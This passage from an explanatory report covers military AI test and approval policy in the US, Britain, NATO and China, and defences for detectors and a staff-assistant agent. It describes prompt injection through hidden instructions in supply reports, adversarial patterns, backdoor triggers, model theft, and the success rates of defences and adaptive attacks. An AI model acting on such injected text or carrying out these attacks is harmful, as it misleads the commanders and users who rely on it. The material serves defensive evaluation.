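Secrecy matters because a contractor can tune a model to a test without meaning to cheat. Suppose the contractor builds 20 versions of the drone model, each of which really detects 80 per cent of vehicles. The contractor tests them all on the same 500 pictures of vehicles and submits the one with the highest score. Chance alone makes each score vary by about 1.8 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will typically score about 83 per cent. That version will score only about 80 per cent on pictures the contractor has never seen.

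A secret collection tests for attacks only if some of its vehicles carry a computed pattern or a backdoor's trigger. The manual gives robustness against adversarial inputs as an example of what testers should measure, but says only that they *may* test the model in the presence of attacks. They *must* evaluate the consequences of possible vulnerabilities in the complete system, though a programme could try to meet that requirement with a written analysis, without asking a red team to design a pattern.

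Testers also have to consider how a model changes when a contractor compresses it to fit different equipment. The version on a drone's small processor may make different errors from the one tested in the laboratory, and an attack that failed on the larger model might work on the smaller one.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It is due for an update when methods for testing them mature. The staff assistant is a language model, so the manual does not cover it, even though public evidence of successful attacks is strongest for language models. The assistant still needs cybersecurity authorisation, and its owners can choose to test it for prompt injection.

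Older rules on cybersecurity testing help fill this gap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires operational tests of cybersecurity to use representative users and a realistic environment. The tests may include network defenders, the help desk and any other system that exchanges information with the one under test. For the assistant, testers could send a headquarters realistic-looking reports that contain hidden instructions and see whether anybody notices the result.

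Operational testers normally cannot stop a system. They report their findings, and the official in charge of the purchase decides whether the programme continues. But US law bars the largest programmes from entering full-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. For important programmes, the Pentagon's director of operational testing must also approve any exception to the manual. A small software project may have no such barrier.

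The right measurements are not obvious either. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, pointed out that a model's technical measures may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. In the helicopter example, the commander needed to know how likely it was that a launcher was present after the model reported nothing, and no accuracy score gives that probability. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found wider gaps in the Pentagon's testing policies. The policies did not consistently reflect leading companies' practices, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. Both practices are particularly necessary for an AI model that changes every few months.

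### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers a narrower group of systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The drone model that points out vehicles to analysts is not such a weapon. The directive would apply if engineers put the same detector in a missile that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds.

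Many autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the fielding stage, the officials are the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some types are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

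The directive requires evidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. It lists cyberattacks, supply chain interference, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Evidence of evasion and poisoning attacks therefore belongs more clearly in this review than in the cybersecurity file.

The most important attack may also differ between the drone model and the missile. If the drone model mistakes a bus for a tank, an analyst wastes a few seconds, but if the missile does, people on the bus may die. An enemy might place a pattern on a civilian vehicle to cause this mistake. Reviewers should therefore ask for tests of attacks that create false targets, although most physical trials published so far, including RAND's, studied how to hide real ones.

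The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flowchart of decisions and a working group to help programmes through the review, but no major new limits on development. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders and operators still have to use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest.

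President Trump ordered another update to the directive in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and then required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued that it should tighten the definitions, because people often confuse the different classes of weapon. The deadline was 3 September 2026, so a programme should check which version applies before relying on the 2023 text.

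### Deadlines in law and presidential policy

Congress has begun to turn some of this guidance into legal duties. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, jailbreaks, model theft and supply-chain attacks. Another section requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for companies that supply AI and write it into their contracts.

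The act also requires a standard way to assess AI models across the department by June 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 2028. Until then, each programme can largely choose its own measures, which makes results hard to compare. The standard method may not set a single limit on acceptable risk.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 overlaps with the act. It gave officials until 3 October to write a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI in national security, and to submit standard test methods. White House officials review both before publication, and the test methods may be partly classified. Companies that bid for military work may therefore have to meet standards that outside researchers cannot read.

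The memorandum also requires contracts or other measures to prevent companies from materially changing an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is mainly meant to keep suppliers from restricting or disabling military systems, but it also matters for testing. If a supplier updated the staff assistant without telling the government, last month's prompt injection results might no longer apply.

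Two proposals would change who oversees these decisions. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would put oversight of autonomous weapons and AI purchases into statute, which the Pentagon cannot rewrite by itself as it can a directive. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate committee's plan for a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and operational test authority. A command that pays for a weapon has some reason to want it to pass its tests. The services already have this conflict because each has its own test agency, but fewer outsiders would look at the new command's results.

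### Speeding up approval

Slow approval can also do harm. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The goal is to authorise tested systems to operate and connect to networks within days or weeks. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues.

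As in the helicopter example, waiting has its own dangers. If drones are attacking a base every night, an imperfect defence next week may save more lives than a well-tested one next year.

The memo also requires officials to reuse approvals and test results from other parts of the government. A test result for a radio or a gun mount will probably hold from one base to another, but a model that recognises drones against a desert sky may be easier to fool over a city. Officials who reuse a test therefore need to check the conditions it was run under as well as the product's name. The services may repeat a safety review only if a material change creates new risk, and it is unclear whether a published attack on an unchanged model would count as a material change.

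An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates defence against drones. This discourages refusals on vague grounds, such as a general worry about adversarial attacks. A vulnerability report with measured success rates would give the official a much better basis for refusing.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. As a directive, it has more force within the ministry than the American tailoring guide has within the Pentagon. It covers military AI generally, not only cybersecurity or weapons. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess their projects' ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upwards.

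The British principles that the directive puts into practice require AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. A team that had ignored published attacks on similar detectors would find it hard to show this for the drone model. But the principles do not specify how many attacks to try or how often they may succeed, so British officials have as much discretion on this point as American ones.

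The two countries also differ in who accepts the cybersecurity risk. Since 2023 the British ministry has been replacing separate security accreditation with Secure by Design, which makes the senior person responsible for a project accountable for its cybersecurity. That person knows the system and can pay for a fix, but also has to deliver the project on time. The American authorising official is more detached from the project and so may find it easier to refuse to accept the risk.

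Britain also reviews the legality of new weapons, as Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. The United States has not joined that protocol but carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy. In either country, a lawyer reviewing the missile would need to know how easily someone could trick it into attacking civilians.

NATO members approve most of their weapons themselves. In 2021 the allies adopted six principles for military AI. Under the reliability principle, a system should have a well-defined use, and its safety, security and robustness should be tested for that use throughout its life. Testing for a specific use fits the evidence on detectors, whose weaknesses vary so much with height, camera and terrain. A revised strategy in 2024 called for test facilities and methods that allies could share.

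An ally's approval can still save time if the ally shares its evidence. If Britain wanted to use the American drone model, it would learn little from the American authorisation alone, since each US organisation sets its own risk tolerance. The test report would be much more useful, but the Americans might refuse to release it because an enemy could also use it to defeat the model.

China has published much less about how it approves particular systems. In 2021 it issued a position paper urging countries to keep military AI under human control. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it proposed banning autonomous weapons that meet a demanding list of conditions, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. That year, state media also announced new regulations on testing military equipment, but gave only a summary. China does not appear to have published a military equivalent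 of the tailoring guide or the American test manual. It may well have classified ones, so the lack of public rules is poor evidence that Chinese forces test their models less thoroughly.

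## Have vulnerability findings changed what armed forces field?

There is little public evidence that a vulnerability finding has changed which AI systems an armed force fields. Armed forces have repaired ordinary software flaws after a warning, but none appears to have said publicly that it withdrew or redesigned a model because of an evasion attack, a backdoor or a prompt injection. The two best-known American restrictions, on DeepSeek's models and on Anthropic's, have more to do with who makes the models and the terms on which they are supplied than with test results. The public record probably understates how often findings lead to changes, because a force that dropped a detector after a printed sheet defeated it would have good reason not to disclose this.

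### Findings that led to repairs

In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer warned in an internal memo that the Army should treat an early prototype of its new command network as "very high risk". Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building the network, Next Generation Command and Control, to link soldiers, sensors and commanders. According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw which information or check what they did with it. After the memo became public, the Army said it had dealt with the problems. So the finding changed the system, but the faults were in access control and monitoring, which engineers know how to repair.

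Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. Agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection, a deeper weakness that the fix did not remove.

The effect of a finding is harder to trace when the weakness is in the model itself. The Pentagon does not appear to have said whether it rejected or altered any of the three language models that clinicians tested for military medicine.

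Even a clearly poor test result may not stop armed forces from using a system more widely. Maven is the Pentagon's main system for finding objects in imagery and video. According to War on the Rocks, 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Maven together with Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven may have improved since the evaluations, but the Pentagon has published no newer figures, so nobody outside the programme can tell.

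The commanders may have known that Maven was less accurate than human analysts and accepted this because it was faster. If analysts can study 100 objects in the time that Maven studies 1,000, they identify 84 correctly and Maven identifies 600. But Maven also gets 400 wrong, so accepting lower accuracy makes sense only if someone catches the errors before a strike.

### Why the United States barred DeepSeek

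The US Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek's products, a few days after the Chinese company released its R1 model. It cited security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. CAISI's test results for DeepSeek, which were poor on both hijacking and jailbreaking, cannot explain the Navy's decision because CAISI published them about eight months later.

CAISI's tests could have influenced Congress, which acted in December 2025. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, notes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. Another part of the act required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its own systems. There is no clear public evidence that legislators relied on the tests. The ban also names a developer and sets no security standard that a later DeepSeek model could meet.

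A rule based on test results would have treated Chinese models differently from one another. CAISI found DeepSeek's agents much easier to hijack than American ones, but no public attack allowed it to hijack GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company.

There is still a reasonable security argument for considering a developer's nationality. A hijacking test measures how vulnerable a model is, but it does not assess whether the developer poses a threat. Chinese law can require companies to help the state's intelligence services, and a developer planting a backdoor could choose a trigger that testers would never guess. Running the model on an isolated American computer would keep users' data out of China, but it would not remove a backdoor. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek has planted one.

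In February 2025 Australia ordered DeepSeek's products off government devices, citing risk. The responsible minister called the policy "country-agnostic". The government does not appear to have published test results to support the decision, so outsiders can't check how much it was based on the product's behaviour rather than its origin.

### From public release to military use in 30 days

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). Meeting this schedule must be a primary criterion when the Pentagon buys models, so a supplier who cannot meet it will be at a disadvantage. The memo does not require every unit to adopt every new model within a month.

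The memo also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Much of the approval process is Pentagon policy, including the AI test manual and the directive on autonomous weapons, so the board could in principle waive large parts of it.

It cannot waive the law that bars the largest programmes from full-rate production until they finish initial operational testing. According to Toh, the fiscal 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives the autonomous weapons directive, and to say which weapons the waiver covers, the reason for it, and how long it lasts. There appears to be no public list of the board's decisions, so it is unclear whether the board has ever waived a security test.

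Hegseth argues that the forces must move quickly because military AI is a race, and that they cannot work with models "that are months or years old". He wants units to try new systems, report problems within days and get updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The memo concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said that the Pentagon now treated barriers such as testing and authorisation as operational risks.

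Some security evidence supports him. Britain's AI Security Institute found newer models harder to jailbreak, so a force that spends a year approving a model may end up with weaknesses that the developer has since reduced. But more capable models were not reliably harder to hijack in the large prompt injection competition, so the results only partly support the memo's claim that models are becoming "more robust every day".

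The memo requires measures of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. It also requires benchmarks for "model objectivity", which it links to removing ideological tuning. The unclassified text has no similar requirement to measure how well a model resists attack, so an official could meet all its numerical targets with a model that is easy to hijack.

### Is 30 days long enough to test a model?

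The critics in War on the Rocks agree that it was right to remove many of the old barriers, but they object that the Pentagon lacks the people, computers and methods to test what it now adopts so quickly. They argue that a language model does many tasks and changes every few months, so a single test before deployment is much less informative than it was for older software. Operators who don't know how a model fails may trust it too much or stop using it after a few bad surprises, so rushed testing could slow adoption.

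Thirty days is enough for some tests, such as running a public set of attacks, and the British testers found their jailbreaks within hours. But CAISI's work on Claude showed that new attacks designed for a model can succeed far more often than public ones, and a short deadline encourages testers to run only the public ones. Someone also has to test the model with the tools and files that each office connects to it.

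Testers' workload has grown as well. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of companies approved to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, testers would have to test one about every 11 days. A missed weakness could also affect many people. Fortune (2026) reports that 1.5 million Pentagon personnel, about 43 per cent of the workforce, were using AI tools in June 2026.

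The Pentagon has fewer independent testers than it did. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half and gave the office seven days to comply. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require. War on the Rocks reports that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models. The services still have their own test agencies, so a programme that leaves the list may still be tested, but with less outside scrutiny.

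The strategy has also missed one of its deadlines. It launched seven "pace-setting projects", including one to build AI agents for battle management, and set a six-month deadline for the first demonstrations. War on the Rocks says that none had taken place by the end of July. The article attributes the Pentagon's difficulties to slow approval and to shortages of engineers, computing power and usable data, and the board cannot fix those shortages by waiving rules.

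By the same account, one authorisation to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and a supplier may have replaced the model several times by then. The 30-day schedule therefore depends on officials reusing earlier approvals for the surrounding system. This is sensible for the servers and network, which stay much the same, but a previous hijacking result is weak evidence about the new model.

### What auditors found in ten projects

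*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's auditor, the GAO, looks at how Pentagon teams handle such problems in practice. It examines the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make military AI safe, lawful and trustworthy so that people will adopt it faster. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected use each. The selected uses included AI agents and systems that recognise targets automatically.

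KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. Four said its requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and include monitoring and verification. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

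The survey shows that such gaps exist in real projects, but it is too small to show how common they are across the Pentagon. It covered ten of the 378 uses, less than 3 per cent. If GAO had drawn the ten at random, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent, but GAO selected them, so even that range does not apply.

The six identified risks are also hard to interpret. A team that looks carefully will usually find some, so the four teams that reported none may have safer systems or have searched less thoroughly. The risks could include ordinary errors as well as attacks. Readers also cannot tell from the count whether any team delayed, restricted or changed its system as a result.

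The answers about monitoring are more worrying because evasion attacks may go unnoticed unless someone checks the model's reports against another source. An official who does not know whether monitoring will happen probably has no firm plan for such checks, although the project may still adopt one before units receive the system.

As of February 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times reports that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete. The council where the department's components discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had run into.

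GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, including how often it should meet. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October. GAO presents responsible practices as a way to field AI faster, which is close to the reasoning of the critics in War on the Rocks. In a blunter letter of 21 September, three Democratic senators worried that agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

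### Anthropic and the supply-chain label

The Pentagon's most public restriction on an AI model in 2026 followed a contract dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's January strategy had already ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days.

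The talks failed, and in March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, still defended the label on CNBC on 20 November. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he tied the label to the company's terms of service, saying "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He complained that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the Pentagon's suppliers build weapons, a model they may not use for weapons makes the supply chain unreliable.

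According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government first claimed that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, after deployment. It abandoned this claim in court but still argued that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed its behaviour. The court also cited occasions on which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

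Anthropic argued that the government had misused a security law to punish it for speaking publicly about the use of AI. Two courts, ruling on different designations, have reached different conclusions. In August, a federal judge in California found the first designation unlawful. The judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

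On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. In their view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. The ruling does not ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

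Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report that cites Reuters. The company argued that the majority had read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover any government contractor. The government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive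 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

The Pentagon's concern fits what security engineers call availability. A commander who relies on Claude to plan an operation would be in trouble if it refused halfway through, or if an update made it refuse the next day. A buyer can reasonably worry about this even if the supplier is honest about its limits.

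The Pentagon's concern is about the supplier's control over the model, and no published test showed that Claude was easier for an enemy to exploit than rival models. In the prompt injection competition, attacks succeeded least often against an Anthropic model. Any company that trains and updates a model could change its behaviour, so that control alone does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon's answer is that Anthropic had made clear which military uses it wanted to prevent, which gave it a motive that other suppliers had not shown.

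A planner who finds a model on a list of supply-chain risks should check why it is there. Claude's supply-chain risk label does not show how often a hidden instruction in a supply report would hijack a staff assistant built on it. To compare Claude with the models it uses instead, the Pentagon would need to test them all in the same way, and it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

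## What can planners do about a weakness that cannot be repaired?

When nobody can repair a weakness, planners can still limit how a force uses the system, check its output against another source, or prepare to stop using it. These measures lower the risk, but most of them have drawbacks even when nobody attacks.

| Measure | Attack it addresses | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permitted use | Any, by limiting the harm | The force loses part of the benefit | Busy units drift into wider use |
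| Second kind of sensor | Patterns and decoys that work on one sensor | Equipment and extra false alarms | One cause defeats both sensors |
| Human review | Decoys and mislabelled targets | Analysts' time | Reviewers trust the model, or never see what it missed |
| Fewer permissions for an agent | Prompt injection | The agent does less work | The agent can still write a misleading summary |
| Secrecy about models and data | Attacks built on a copy | Outsiders and allies cannot test the model | Attacks transfer from public models |
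| Spare models | Theft of the weights | Each model has less training data | The attack transfers to the spare |
| Monitoring | Attacks that the enemy repeats | Analysts' time | The enemy attacks only once |
| Rapid retraining | A pattern the defender has found | Retesting | The enemy designs a new pattern |
| Fallback method | Any, once someone notices it | Staff and practice | It is too slow, or people have forgotten it |

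*First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) argues that defenders can reduce such weaknesses but never eliminate them, because operators cannot be sure what a model has learned. Most measures for reducing them also need planning before units receive the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that by then a force has largely settled how well people can oversee the system.

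### Narrower uses and fewer permissions

A force can often keep the safer uses of a model and give up the dangerous ones. In the invented launcher example, even when every launcher carried a pattern, the model still helped analysts choose which sites to examine, but it was no longer good enough to clear a helicopter's route. The air force could keep using it to choose sites and forbid its use for clearing routes. The helicopter would then have to wait for analysts to check its route, and a headquarters short of analysts might be tempted to clear the route anyway if the model found no launchers.

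Narrow instructions also make an AI agent harder to hijack. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new prompt injections to test defences, attacked an undefended agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a simulated bank. The attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the agent to decide what to do, and 13.9 per cent when the user specified the task fully. The groups of tasks were small, but the other settings mostly showed the same pattern. So an officer who asks the assistant to summarise twelve named reports probably takes less risk than one who asks it to deal with the morning's reports.

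The agent's permissions limit what a successful attack can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. The article recommends assuming that an attacker could use any tool the model can use. It also repeats the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. While the staff assistant reads a captured document, for example, it should not be able to send email or open other files. Ordinary software should enforce this limit, because an attacker's text could cause the model to ignore a written instruction.

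The rule does not protect the summary itself. A hidden instruction can make the model leave out a fuel shortage without using any tool, so an officer still has to check the original reports when a decision depends on them. If the remaining risk is too great, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

### What defences against prompt injection cost

Developers can also put a filter in front of the agent or add controls on its actions. To judge such a defence, a planner needs to know what share of attacks still succeed and what share of tasks the agent still completes. The table gives both figures from AutoDojo, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026).

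| Defence | Agent tested | Successful attacks (per cent) | Tasks completed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | from under 10 to 0 | from 89.5 to 54.4 |
| Progent, which restricts the agent's actions | An open-weight model in a messaging service | from 58 to 10.8 | from 47.5 to 20.8 |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted text | GPT-4o mini | from 45 to 5 | from 70 to 32.5 |
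| PromptArmor, a filter | GPT-4o mini | from 45 to 12.5 | from 70 to 75 |

The models and attacks differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defences. The PIGuard figure for completed tasks also comes from runs without attacks, while the others come from runs under attack. Still, three of the four defences prevented a large share of useful work. If PIGuard reduced the staff assistant's completed tasks by as much as it did the tested agent's, officers would have to do about 35 more of every 100 tasks by hand.

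PIGuard's perfect score was also misleading. It stopped all the fixed attacks, but AutoDojo's new ones still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. Progent did better. A new attack designed with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time on average across three settings, compared with 4.2 per cent for the standard attack. But the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. In the simulated office, no attack had worked even without Progent, yet adding it cut the share of tasks completed from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent. A force should therefore test whether its own agent needs a defence before adding one.

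PromptArmor appears to offer the best trade-off in the table, but its lead is uncertain. All the GPT-4o mini percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that the tests used about 40 cases. The gap between CaMeL and PromptArmor would then be only three successful attacks. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model.

Newer commercial models do better in their developers' tests. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with two safeguards, one that inspects incoming material and another that blocks dangerous actions. In 129 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each, attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time without the safeguards and never with them. In 40 programming scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, one safeguard cut the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to four. Anthropic did not report with these results how often the safeguards blocked ordinary tasks.

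That omission is common. *The Price of Safety* (2026) notes that most papers on defences for an agent's stored memory report how many attacks succeed but include little about how much the defences impair ordinary work. Some attacks may also contain nothing for a filter to catch. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that existing defences failed against attacks aimed at the agent's reasoning about its task. In a supply report, such an attack might be a false statement that fuel has already arrived, which looks like any other line.

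### RAND's tests of spare models and shuffled pixels

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested two defences for sensor models on the small image classifier they had attacked in their experiment on the value of secrecy.

The first defence was to keep spare models. The defender splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and puts one into service. If someone steals that model, the defender replaces it with a spare that the thief has never seen. The thief then has to rely on attacks transferring from the stolen model to the spare.

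But a model trained on a third of the data is weaker. Against an attacker with no knowledge of the target, the three smaller models were only 10 to 12 per cent accurate, compared with 18 per cent for the model trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that spares might be advisable only when theft is very likely. Their figures suggest that spares are better only if the chance of theft is above 60 to 80 per cent, assuming the defender always notices a theft and switches in time. Spares would then give 10 to 12 per cent accuracy whether or not a theft occurs, while a single model gives 8 per cent after a theft and 18 per cent otherwise. Even above that threshold the gain is nearly worthless, because guessing among ten labels gives 10 per cent.

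Training each spare on all the data would avoid the weaker models but would probably not help much against a thief. In RAND's earlier experiment, an attacker who had the training data and the model's design, but not its weights, still cut accuracy to 10 per cent. A thief attacking a spare trained on the same data would be in a similar position.

The second defence shuffled the pixels of every picture in a secret way before passing it to the model. An attacker who cannot reproduce the shuffling cannot easily work out which changes would fool the model. Zhang and colleagues reported that this made attacks much less effective, but gave no figure. The model's normal accuracy fell by 20 per cent, because such models rely on patterns in neighbouring pixels, which shuffling breaks up.

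Shuffling is applied to every picture, so it also lowers accuracy on those the enemy has not attacked. Suppose it cuts accuracy on those pictures from 73 to 53 per cent and stops the attack completely, raising accuracy on attacked pictures from 18 to 53 per cent. Shuffling then improves overall accuracy only if the enemy attacks more than about 36 per cent of the pictures. An enemy who captures a drone may recover the shuffling method along with the model.

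These results come from one small classifier, so the ministry would need to repeat the tests on its own detector. But they show why the ministry should measure how a defence affects the detector's performance on ordinary pictures before adopting it.

### How much a second sensor helps

A printed pattern that fools a camera model will not usually fool radar. Suppose the air force in the launcher example adds a radar model to its camera model. Each model misses 20 per cent of launchers and gives a false alarm at 5 per cent of empty sites. The air force treats a detection by either model as a warning.

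Suppose two sensors each miss 20 per cent of launchers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same launcher 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. But if one launcher in ten stands inside a steel shed that hides it from both sensors, each sensor must miss about 11 per cent of the other launchers to miss 20 per cent overall. If their errors on those other launchers are independent, both sensors miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.11, or about 11 per cent, of all launchers. Adding the second sensor then cuts misses by less than half, rather than by four-fifths.

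The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule, as before, with a launcher at half the sites.

| Situation | Launchers missed | Chance of a launcher when nothing is detected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only, no attack | 20% | 17% |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 4% | 4% |
| Both sensors, one launcher in ten hidden from both | 11% | 11% |
| Both sensors, a pattern makes the camera miss 80% | 16% | 15% |
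| Both sensors, one cover hides the same 80% from both | 80% | 47% |

With radar, the commander could send the helicopter even if the enemy was certain to use the pattern, because 15 per cent is below the limit of 20. A cover that worked against both sensors would remove that benefit. Adding radar also nearly doubles the false alarms, from 5 to about 10 per cent of empty sites.

Zhang and colleagues cited an interview with a DARPA expert in support of combining sensors, but did not test the idea themselves. They also drew lessons from the investigation of the fatal Uber crash in 2018. The car's software seems to have relied on whichever of its three sensors had just detected something, instead of combining their data. Two of the three failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The researchers reasoned that a case unusual enough to confuse one model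 may confuse another, since the models use the same basic technology.

They recommended software that keeps a record of each object and adds new detections to it, even when the sensors disagree about what the object is. Uber later made a similar change, and the investigators reported that it would have prevented the collision. This is good evidence against discarding an object's history. But it comes from a single accident that involved no attacker, so it cannot show how well combined sensors would resist an enemy.

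Even when errors are independent, a majority vote among three sensors like those above would miss about 10 per cent of launchers. A rule of acting on any single detection would miss fewer than 1 per cent but give false alarms at 14 per cent of empty sites. A planner who fears a missed launcher more than a wasted search should prefer the second rule.

RAND also suggested a cheaper check that uses only the camera. Several models would process the same picture at different sizes, since a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. If their results differed, a person would review the picture. RAND did not test this either, and smoke or a tarpaulin would affect all the models.

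### Can a human reviewer catch the error?

People who work with automated systems tend to rely on them too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two resulting errors: failing to act because the system gave no warning, and following the system when it is wrong.

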